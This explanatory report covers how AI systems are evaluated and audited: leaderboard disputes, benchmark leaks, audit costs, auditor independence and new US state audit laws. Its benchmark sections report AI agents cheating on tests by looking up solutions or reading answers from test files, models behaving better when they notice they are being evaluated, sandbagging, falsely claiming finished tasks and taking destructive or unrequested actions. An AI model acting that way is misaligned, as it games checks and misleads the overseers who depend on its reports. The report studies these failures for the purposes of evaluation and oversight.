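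LMArena has a stronger case on the size of the gain from testing many versions. Simulations by Singh and colleagues gave figures that are hard to reconcile, with a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replies that these figures depend on a spread of quality that the researchers chose, and puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports LMArena. In close contests, the standard error of a rating based on *n* votes is about 350/√*n* points, or roughly 6 points for 3,000 votes. The best of 50 identical copies will on average score about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 points. A 14-point lead means an expected win rate of 52%. LMArena also keeps collecting votes after a model's release, which gradually removes the lucky part of its score.

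However, developers test different versions of a model rather than identical copies, and choose the one LMArena's voters like best. Singh and colleagues tried this with two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Testing several versions does that if the voters' favourite is also the best model for everyone else. Fresh votes can correct for luck, but not for the choice of a model that suits LMArena's voters, because the new voters have the same tastes as the old ones.

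Llama 4 showed how large that effect can be. In April 2025 Meta advertised second place on LMArena for an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked around 32nd when LMArena tested it.

Developers can also train their models on the kinds of questions voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of all LMArena's data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. They trained a model on different mixtures of data and found that raising the share of LMArena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a related test, ArenaHard, with little benefit elsewhere. LMArena objects that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions with an AI as the judge. Singh and colleagues had already noted that ArenaHard's results correlate 98.6% with LMArena's.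 But a correlation among ordinary models need not hold for one trained on this kind of question, so the experiment shows that such training could raise scores on LMArena but doesn't establish by how much.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as an open model. LMArena criticizes the researchers for putting the share of open models at 8.8% when its own figure is 40.9%. The paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models, whose weights are public but whose training data may not be, brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. Both sides also have potential conflicts of interest. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models LMArena ranks, and LMArena says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in the first months of 2025. LMArena depends on the large developers to keep supplying models.

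Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to make five changes: publish every score, including private ones; limit the number of private tests; retire open and closed models at equal rates; choose contests to reduce uncertainty rather than favour large developers; and list the models it had retired. They had counted 205 models that had almost disappeared from contests, while LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired.

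The policy LMArena published in May 2025 fully grants only the last request, with a public list of retired models from that June. Any developer may still test several versions in private, and LMArena shares those results only with the developer. If a developer tests more than ten at once, LMArena marks the score "provisional" until the released model has collected 2,000 new votes. The ten highest-ranked models continue to appear more often than most others, which LMArena defends as better for visitors. It also promised to release all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025. Outsiders could then recalculate the ranking, which is a real gain, but they could not tell from the votes how many versions a developer tried and dropped.

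The platform now sells detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies, so it has a financial interest in keeping the developers it ranks as customers. Its revenue reached an annual rate of $100 million in June 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

### Leaked questions and models that notice the test

A fixed test has a different weakness, because its questions can end up in a model's training data. This can happen by accident, since developers train on huge amounts of internet text. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI measured the effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They wrote about 1,000 new problems to match a popular public test in style and difficulty, then gave both sets to the same models. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the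 new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The best models of the time showed little or no drop.

An agent with internet access can look up answers it hasn't memorised. For *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the company Dreadnode gave 22 models tasks from a public cybersecurity benchmark and checked how they solved them. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the answer from the testing software's files. Excluding those passes, the average was 26.1%. Dreadnode then told the models not to cheat, in increasingly strict terms. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some models cheated more after a warning than before it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's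 own evaluations of what models can do, and notes that a model may seem to have an ability when it has only exploited the task.

Checking a sample of the transcripts would catch much of this. If a platform publishes only a pass rate, readers can't tell whether a system solved the problems or copied the answers.

Models can also recognise that they are in a test and behave better than usual. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best model tested, when shown one transcript from a test and one from real use, could tell which was the test about 83% of the time. Newer models are probably better at it. This is a serious problem for tests of conduct, because an agent that cheats only when nobody is checking would get an excellent score. It has little effect on tests of ability, where a model has to produce the right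 answer either way, unless the model deliberately holds back.

Arena cited this problem in October 2026, when it announced a funding round that valued it at $3.1 billion. The company argued that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model notices that it is being tested, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena therefore added a ranking based on what models do for its users. It covers whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or claim to have finished a task when they haven't. In the preliminary results, several OpenAI models were near the top, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. These results roughly agree with Gray Swan's ranking for cheating, and agreement between two quite different methods is better evidence than either result alone. A real user's request is harder to recognise as a test than an invented scenario, but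 the user has to notice the false claim, which is not easy when the work is long or technical.

### Hidden tests and open ones

Platforms usually guard against leaks by keeping their questions private, as Gray Swan does with its benchmark items. But the questions stay secret only if the developer never receives them. NIST runs the software on its own computers, so the test photographs never leave. A leaderboard that tests a closed model sends every question to the developer's servers, and unless the developer has agreed not to keep them, the company being tested may have access to the questions. Singh and colleagues note that developers who connect their own models to LMArena can collect all of the requests sent to them.

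Secrecy also makes the platform harder to check. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) classes both LMArena and Scale AI, which writes its own test questions, as private evaluators because they hide some or all of the process. Outsiders can't look for ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys or a choice of topics that suits one developer. They also have to trust the platform's account of who has seen the questions. In January 2025, the public learned that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a hidden mathematics benchmark by the research group Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, and Epoch AI withheld some problems from OpenAI, but some of the mathematicians who wrote the questions had not known about the arrangement.

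Anyone can repeat open tests, correct them and argue about whether they measure the right thing. A small vendor can use them to find faults in its system before selling it. Open tests work well when new, but badly once developers have had a year to practise on them.

AILuminate combines the two. MLCommons released 12,000 practice prompts of the same kind as the 12,000 hidden ones, so developers can see what the test involves and critics can inspect examples. If a chatbot breaks the rules in 0.5% of its answers to the practice prompts but 3% of its answers to the hidden ones, its developer has probably trained it on the practice prompts. A platform could also publish each year's hidden questions when it replaces them, so outsiders could check old results without spoiling new ones.

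A platform could fairly easily produce new questions for a ranking tool by generating fresh applications for every round. Getting access to the tool would be harder.

### Faults that users find

Users have access that testers lack, and they try things testers might not think of. In September 2020, people on Twitter noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces over Black ones, and began posting pairs of faces to test it. Their examples were striking but not systematic. Twitter's own researchers, who had the means to measure the bias, then ran a systematic test and found that it was smaller than the viral posts suggested. When comparing a white and a Black face, the software favoured the white one 4 percentage points more often than an equal split. Twitter largely removed the automatic cropping in 2021.

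Some projects collect such observations systematically. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has published 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, gathered from software forums and discussion sites. An AI model sorts them into categories. Overeagerness is the largest, with 43% of the reports, and 17% concern destructive actions. The project rates 121 incidents as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, as the project makes clear.

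Even if every report were true, the collection could not be used to rank products, because totals don't account for how much each product is used. An agent with 1,000 complaints from ten million sessions has a rate of one in 10,000. An agent with 100 complaints from 100,000 sessions has a rate of one in 1,000, which is ten times worse, but it would look better in a list of totals. Programmers who post on forums are also not typical users. Reports like these are more useful for deciding what to test next. For example, few reports in this collection describe cheating on tests and scores, while many describe the unrequested actions that Arena has begun to rank.

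Donated data can support much firmer conclusions, because software records everything a volunteer sees, not only what annoys them. *Does This Button Work?* (2022), by Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky for the non-profit Mozilla, used such data to test whether YouTube's users can get rid of recommendations they don't want. Nearly 23,000 volunteers installed a browser extension with a button for rejecting a video, and were randomly divided into groups. For each group, the extension passed rejections to YouTube through a different one of the site's own feedback tools, except in a control group, where it did nothing. The researchers then compared how many similar videos YouTube went on to recommend. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while the dislike button prevented only 12%. The volunteers did not represent YouTube's users as a whole, but random assignment made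 the comparison between buttons fair. The researchers did not need YouTube's agreement and ran the study without it.

People who test a system without permission take a legal risk, though. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) examines this risk, mainly under French law. An outside tester may well break the site's terms of service, and a company can pursue them for it whatever they find. The evidence may also fail in court. If a flight-booking site promises to list the cheapest flights first, one search with a more expensive flight on top proves that the promise is false. But to show that the site secretly favours one airline, the tester has to infer its method from many searches, and a judge is likely to give that less weight. In either case, finding no violation proves little, for the same reason that clean test runs rule out only fairly common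 faults. Testers of the ranking tool face a further obstacle, because a court might reject results based on real CVs that they had collected online without the owners' consent (Le Merrer et al., 2022).

### Do vendors improve when a test names them?

The best-known evidence that public testing changes products comes from two studies of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Accuracy was 8.1 to 20.6 percentage points lower for women than for men, and 11.8 to 19.2 points lower for darker faces than for lighter ones. The researchers named the companies in the paper and told them the results before publication.

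Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, a little over a year after the first one, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions of their systems. Raji and Buolamwini also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had left out.

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
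|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three named companies had improved a great deal, while the two others, Amazon and Kairos, were about as bad as the named ones had been at the start. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the publicity mattered. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving, from a worse position. The named companies also knew which test to prepare for. A vendor could have improved its result on photographs of politicians without doing as well on blurred pictures from a security camera, and a second, hidden set of photographs would have shown whether this had happened.

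Amazon rejected the findings, arguing that the test did not reflect how its customers used the product. NIST's hidden test might have helped resolve the argument, at least for face recognition, which is a different task from guessing gender. But Amazon had not submitted an algorithm for NIST's study that December. The company said its service ran in the cloud and NIST's method was not set up to test it.

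## What does each method cost, and who pays?

NIST's face recognition tests are free for developers to enter because American taxpayers fund them. For most other AI audits, the audited organisation pays, and the price rarely becomes public. The available figures come from official forecasts, researchers' bills and the budgets of organisations that employ experts.

| Method | What the money buys | Public figure | Kind of figure |
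|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation-based audit | Yearly bias audit under New York's Local Law 144 | No independent figure | Vendors' own prices only |
| Documentation-based audit | Yearly audit of a very large platform under the DSA | €55,000 to €545,000 | EU forecast, 2020 |
| In-depth expert audit | One inspection or audit of a platform by public authorities | €50,000 to €300,000 | EU forecast, 2020 |
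| In-depth expert audit | Outside testing of a frontier model | No standard price | Private contracts |
| Certification | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | No standard price | Certifiers' quotations |
| Certification | Verifying one high-risk system under the AI Act | €3,000 to €7,500 | EU forecast, 2021 |
| Public evaluation platform | Testing nine models on nine sets of agent tasks | About $40,000 | Researchers' bill, 2025 |

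### How far to trust the figures

Buyers of New York's bias audits have trouble finding out the usual price. AI Audits USA, which sells these audits, complains that most customers must sit through a sales demonstration to get a price, but it has a commercial interest in saying so because it publishes its own flat fees. An audit costs more when it covers more tools, when the data is messy, or when the auditor has to infer applicants' race or sex. Other vendors sell software that automates the calculation and advertise it as far cheaper than an audit by hand. The software may make the calculation cheaper, but someone still has to check the data.

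The DSA figures date from before the law existed, so they are not the fees EY, Deloitte or KPMG later charged. EU officials expected all the extra duties on the largest platforms to cost each company between €300,000 and €3.5 million a year, with the audit making up less than a fifth of that. The estimate for inspections by public authorities comes from draft tables attached to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2020). The board, which reviews the Commission's forecasts, called the draft's assessment of compliance costs insufficient.

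In 2021 the Commission forecast that the AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth €170,000, before verification costs. The figure looks small partly because it excludes the company's quality-management system. A study for the Commission estimated that a company starting from nothing would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Under the Act, a vendor of hiring tools will assess its own product, so it may not have to pay an outside assessor, but it will still need a quality-management system.

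ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers usually quote a price for each client, but the length of the audit gives a rough idea of the bill. If a certifier charged a hypothetical $2,000 a day for two days of Stage 1, nine days of Stage 2 and three days for each of two surveillance visits, the vendor would pay $34,000 over the three years.

Frontier testing has no price list, so the nearest substitute is the cost of employing the testers. AVERI, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier AI auditing, is seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff and had raised $7.5 million at its launch, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. That is $930,000 per person, or about $460,000 a year if the money has to last two years. The UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, Brundage and colleagues report,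 but that budget also covers the institute's other work. Neither figure is the price of an audit, but at AVERI's assumed yearly cost per person, five people spending three months on one company would cost about $580,000 for their time alone.

The best-documented costs are those of a public platform. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by AI agents at tasks such as fixing software and booking flights, or less than $2 per attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which used most of the same tests, puts the median cost of adding another agent at roughly $800 in fees to the model's provider. These figures leave out a lot of labour. Setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week, and Kapoor's team had to build its own system for running hundreds of virtual machines at once. The team also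 had to discard results it had paid for after discovering that test data had leaked into one agent.

The fees vary widely by model. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), 150 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost 10 cents. Unless the platform gets a discount, it pays the price set by the company whose model it is testing.

### What the fee leaves out

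An audit also costs the auditee staff time, delay and some risk of a leak. Suppose the ranking tool's vendor commissions an expert audit before a launch:

| Cost | Invented figures | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's fee | Fixed price | $50,000 |
| Staff time | 400 hours at $100 | $40,000 |
| Delay | Four weeks of lost sales at $30,000 a week | $120,000 |
| Security risk | 1% chance of a leak costing $5 million | $50,000 |
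| **Total** | | **$260,000** |

The audit fee is less than a fifth of the total cost, and halving it would save a vendor less than finishing the audit a week sooner. The mix of costs depends on the method. A documentation-based audit mostly takes up the time of the people who find and explain the records. Deep access adds the security risk, and a stolen model could cost a frontier developer far more than $5 million. A public platform can test a product already on sale without delaying anything, but the platform's operator then bears most of the cost.

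Delay is the easiest of these costs to exaggerate. If the vendor gives auditors access while it is still building the tool, the audit may not delay the launch at all. If the audit finds a serious fault, the weeks spent fixing it are due to the fault rather than the audit.

### One audit for a thousand buyers

Buyers of the same AI system could share much of the spending on audits. Suppose 1,000 employers buy the same ranking tool and each pays $5,000 for its own check. That comes to $5 million for 1,000 shallow audits, most of which repeat the same work. A single $500,000 audit would cost a tenth as much, or $500 per employer. With a hundred times the budget of any one check, the auditors could read the code and interview the engineers, which nobody can do for $5,000. The shared audit is cheaper than separate checks if more than 100 employers split the cost.

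A shared audit can't cover how each employer sets up the tool. If every employer also spent $500 checking its own settings and results, the total would be $1 million, still a fifth of the original bill. Any fault the shared audit misses also goes unnoticed at all 1,000 companies. If each company had its own auditor, one of them might catch the fault, but the other 999 companies would benefit only if whoever found it told them.

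Finding someone to pay is the harder problem. No employer will spend $500,000 on an audit that is worth $5,000 to it, and once the report is public, employers can use it without paying. Only the vendor gains enough from all 1,000 sales to cover the bill by itself. It therefore makes economic sense for the vendor to pay, but the auditor then works for the company it is supposed to judge.

### Small firms

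A $50,000 audit costs a start-up with $1 million in annual revenue 5% of that revenue, while it costs a company with $1 billion only 0.005%. The start-up's system may be simpler to audit, but not a thousand times simpler. Brundage and colleagues accept that small start-ups unable to manage even a basic audit might decide not to launch a product. Strict audit rules could therefore protect large vendors from competition.

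The usual way to spare small companies the cost of an audit is to exempt them. The DSA bases its exemption on the number of users, which works tolerably for social media, where harm tends to grow with the audience. It would work less well for hiring, since software from a vendor with ten employees can reject a million applicants. Thresholds based on computing power or spending are easy to administer, but they measure danger only indirectly and go out of date as developers change how they build models. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions. They also warn that a threshold that catches too many companies at once could encourage auditors to churn out poor work, in which case small firms would be paying for audits that don't protect anyone.

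Another option is to lower fees. The AI Act requires assessors to charge smaller providers less, but leaves open who makes up the difference. Free public tests help small vendors without raising this problem, because vendors can run the tests themselves before paying an auditor.

### When the auditee chooses and pays

Under the **auditee-pays model**, the audited company picks its auditor and pays the fee. An auditor who reports a serious fault risks losing that client next year and gaining a reputation for strictness that deters others. Even without bribery, an auditor who depends on a client's goodwill may sincerely come to see a borderline case the client's way. Brundage and colleagues fear that AI auditing could become rubber-stamping, as they say financial auditing did before the 2008 crisis.

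Laws on AI audits have mostly let companies keep paying their own auditors. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* notes that Local Law 144 disqualifies auditors with a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The audit fee can't count as such an interest, or no paid auditor would qualify. While the DSA was still a draft, the Counter Extremism Project (2021) pointed out that platforms would finance their own audits. Platforms also choose the audit firm, so they can replace one after a critical report, as X did when it switched from FTI to BDO. Other platforms mostly chose from a few firms. According to the DSA Observatory, EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat in the first round.

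A company can also put pressure on auditors by controlling access to its models, even if it pays them nothing. Frontier evaluators need access to the next model as well as the current one, and Brundage and colleagues observe that this may discourage them from publishing anything that would annoy the developer.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence on the auditee-pays model comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year randomised experiment run with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year to measure their wastewater and chimney emissions. As safeguards, the rules barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three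 years in a row and allowed the regulator to revoke a firm's certificate for false reports.

Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that should have cost around 40,000 at a typical textile factory. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

Of the 473 plants in the study, about half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

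- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, known as back-checks.
- In the second year, they tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

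Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the invented readings were just below the limit, presumably because they would attract less attention there than much lower readings would. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

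About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system than at the others. The fall came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. The size of the fall is less certain than its direction, since capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

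The experiment can't show which of the four changes produced the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent numbers. If plants still chose their own auditors, they could look for lenient ones no matter who paid. The study also lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

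AI audits could copy this design where there is a number to check. A second auditor can recalculate an impact ratio from the same records, provided the vendor has kept them, or rerun a test on the same version of the model. An opinion on "systemic risk" is much harder to back-check, because two honest auditors may disagree. The factories also cleaned up because they feared a regulator willing to shut them down. Better audits would probably have changed less in New York, where the city has seldom enforced its law. In Gujarat, between a quarter and just over a third of the plants filed no audit in a given year, with no significant difference between the two systems.

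### Who else could pay?

**Philanthropy** already pays for much of the testing of frontier models, alongside fees from developers. A donor has no product to get approved, so a charity can fund tests that no company would commission. But donors have their own interests. AVERI's donors include the insurer and certifier AIUC, which would profit if audits became normal, and employees of leading AI companies. The Decoder quotes Brundage as saying these employees "know where the bodies are buried", but they may also own shares in the companies. Donations are also hard to rely on, because a donor can lose interest when an audit programme needs to repeat its tests.

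**Public money** frees auditors from depending on a client for income. The Netherlands Court of Audit could fail six of nine algorithms without risking a future contract. But taxpayers then pay to check private companies' products, a new government can cut the budget, and the state may be reluctant to publish bad news about systems it uses itself. Governments can also fund the growth of the assurance market instead of funding audits. The OECD's entry on the *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) describes an £11 million British fund for new assurance methods. The British technology ministry's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that the country's 524 AI assurance companies added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, so the fund equals about 1% of that amount. The roadmap adds that independent third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market.

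**Insurers** lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have reason to want an honest audit. Brundage and colleagues consider them natural clients for auditors. The industry body techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that insurers already take assurance into account when they decide what to cover, though techUK represents companies that would benefit. An insurer's losses stop at the policy limit. If it covers a developer for $50 million and a failure does $2 billion of damage, it bears 2.5% of the harm and has little reason to pay for an audit thorough enough to prevent the rest. It can also refuse to cover AI at all, which costs less than auditing it. And if insurers compete for their business, developers who would have looked for a lenient auditor may look for a lenient insurer instead.

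**Buyers** are better clients than vendors because they want to know the truth about what they are buying. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. A thousand employers could form a club and pay $500 each for the shared audit described above, but the club would have to keep the report from everyone else, including rejected applicants, or lose its members. Credit-rating agencies once charged investors, but in the 1970s they began charging the companies they rated. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share reports without paying.

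A **pooled levy** makes the whole industry pay for audits, so no company can punish an auditor by withholding a fee. Even a 0.01% levy on $100 billion of revenue would raise $10 million a year, more than AVERI had raised when it launched.

The EU already charges the largest platforms a levy of this kind, though it pays for the Commission's own supervision and the platforms pay for their audits separately. The fees for 2025 totalled €58.2 million, according to Kroet's *EU Commission gathered €58m in fees for supervising digital platforms* (2025). The Commission spent only €42.6 million of that on the work the fee covers, partly because it hired staff later than planned, and it will count the surplus when it estimates its costs for 2027. For 2026 it charged €54.8 million, and every company paid on time, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament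 and the Council* (2026). Eleven court cases over the fees were open in March 2026, brought by the companies behind services including Facebook, TikTok, Google Search, Amazon and Zalando. In 2025 the EU's General Court had annulled the first year's fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act, and those cases are now on appeal. A levy therefore needs careful drafting and enough money in reserve to survive a lawsuit.

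A levy also does little good if the audited company still picks its auditor, which is why Gujarat combined central payment with **assigned auditors**. Assignment stops companies from shopping around for an auditor, but it can give them one who doesn't understand their system. For hiring tools, a regulator could draw at random from a list of firms that know the field. Few firms could audit frontier models, so the draw would hardly be random, and a developer might reasonably object to an auditor who had just worked for a rival. Assigned auditors also don't compete on price, so somebody has to set the fee. If it is too low, auditors will skip the work, as they did in Gujarat before the reform.

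Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these models yet because there is little evidence on how they perform, and they call for research. New York would be a good place to start because its law already produces yearly audits with numerical results. The city could assign auditors at random to half of the employers, pay those auditors from a common fund, and have a second firm recalculate a fifth of the figures.

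## Who would run the audits, and who would check the auditors?

A regulator can assign auditors at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, only if it has enough competent ones to choose from. The organisations that could audit AI differ widely in what they know and in what they can make a company hand over.

### Seven kinds of auditor

| Candidate | Skill | Legal powers | Independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
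| Accounting and security firms | Strong on records and controls, variable on AI models | None beyond the contract | The auditee usually chooses and pays them | By far the largest workforce |
| Specialist non-profits, such as METR | Strong on model behaviour | None beyond the contract | No shareholders, but they need donors and developers' goodwill | Small teams |
| Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Strong on frontier models | Mostly none, so they rely on developers' consent | No client to lose, but ministers may also want AI investment | More than 100 technical staff at the British institute |
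| Regulators | Strong on the law, variable on AI | Can demand evidence and impose fines | No client to lose, but exposed to politics | Few staff for the number of companies |
| National audit offices | Strong on public administration | Legal access to government records | Report to parliament | A handful of AI audits at a time |
| Universities | Strong on methods | None | Free to publish, though some rely on industry money | Mostly one-off studies |
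| Journalists | Strong on finding hidden facts | Public-records laws | No contract with the auditee | A few long investigations |

Few AI specialists work for organisations with legal powers to demand access. METR can read a developer's internal records only while the developer agrees. The ICO can force a company to undergo a data-protection audit, but it supervises the whole British economy. National audit offices can compel disclosure only from the bodies they supervise, so the Netherlands Court of Audit could examine the ranking tool if a ministry used it, but not if only the retailer did. Journalists face a similar limit. Lighthouse Reports got Amsterdam's code because public-records law covers the city, but a private vendor could have ignored the request.

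A regulator can appoint outside specialists to run audits. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf and can demand access to the model, including its source code. British financial regulators can similarly order a review of a bank by a "skilled person", choose the reviewer themselves and make the bank pay. In both cases the reviewer works for the regulator, and the company cannot legally refuse access as it could by ending a contract with an auditor it had hired itself.

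Private firms would probably still do most of the auditing, because nobody else has the staff. Accountants know how to test whether a procedure exists and whether employees follow it, but few of them could tell that a model is sandbagging. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that audits need both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. Desai discloses that she runs Schellman, a security-assessment firm that sells AI assurance.

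### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

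The Act covers catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must have contributed by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The Act does not cover biased hiring tools, whoever makes them.

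From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Each developer must also hire a third party every year to check whether it complies with the Act's rules on the framework and related disclosures. A company that grows past the threshold later has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Competence | The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety |
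| Independence | Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result |
| Access | The auditor gets everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require on-site reading and restrict notes and copies |
| Report | It covers compliance, material deviations, internal controls, methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it |
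| Publication | The developer posts a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it, and sends the redacted report to the state's emergency-management agency and attorney general |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue |

Lawmakers clarified who qualifies as an auditor, what the audit covers and how company secrets are protected after Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency agency raised concerns, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. They also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028.

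The main weakness is the audit criteria. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, but the developer chooses the threshold. A company could therefore pass by keeping to a threshold that is too high. The Act also doesn't require the auditor to test any model, so an audit could consist mostly of reading documents and interviewing staff. It must at least include a detailed assessment of internal controls, so the auditor has to do more than confirm that the framework is on the website.

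Illinois's independence rule doesn't explicitly bar auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audit. Financial auditors in the US once had a similar conflict of interest. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from other work for it, and Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. Congress then barred auditors of public companies from selling many kinds of consulting to the same client, and required the lead partner on an audit to step aside after five years. Illinois adopted neither rule, though a court might decide that a large consulting contract is a "financial interest" under the Act. Desai warns about firms auditing controls that they helped to design.

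State officials may also learn less than the auditor does. They receive the redacted report, and if they ask the developer for access, it can redact the report on the same grounds. The developer must keep the unredacted version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so an investigator might obtain it later. But the Act creates no duty or special channel for an auditor to warn the state directly. American financial auditors have had such a duty since 1995. If a client's board fails to address a serious illegal act, the company must notify the Securities and Exchange Commission within one business day of the auditor's formal report, and the auditor must do so if the company doesn't.

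Other parts of the Act partly fill this gap. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. The developer also may not retaliate against employees responsible for handling safety incidents who report a substantial danger or a violation, but an auditor's staff are not the developer's employees.

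A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company the Illinois Act covers. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover under the DSA. The Illinois penalties are probably too small to make a developer delay a profitable model, though published criticism from a named auditor might do more damage than the fine. The Illinois Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

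### California's register and Virginia's study

California and Virginia began with the auditors instead. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises their new laws. The Coalition campaigns for such audits and advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California measures.

Under California's SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to write standards and procedures for independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that would assess AI systems for developers that volunteer. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. In Virginia, HB 797 requires the legislature's technology commission to study how the state could license IVOs and to recommend a law. The Coalition expects legislators to consider the recommended law in early 2027.

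| Measure | Who has to undergo an audit? | Who may act as auditor? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Any firm the developer picks that meets the Act's general tests |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | IVOs, under standards that working groups will write |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Only registered people and companies |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | Undecided until the state passes a licensing law |

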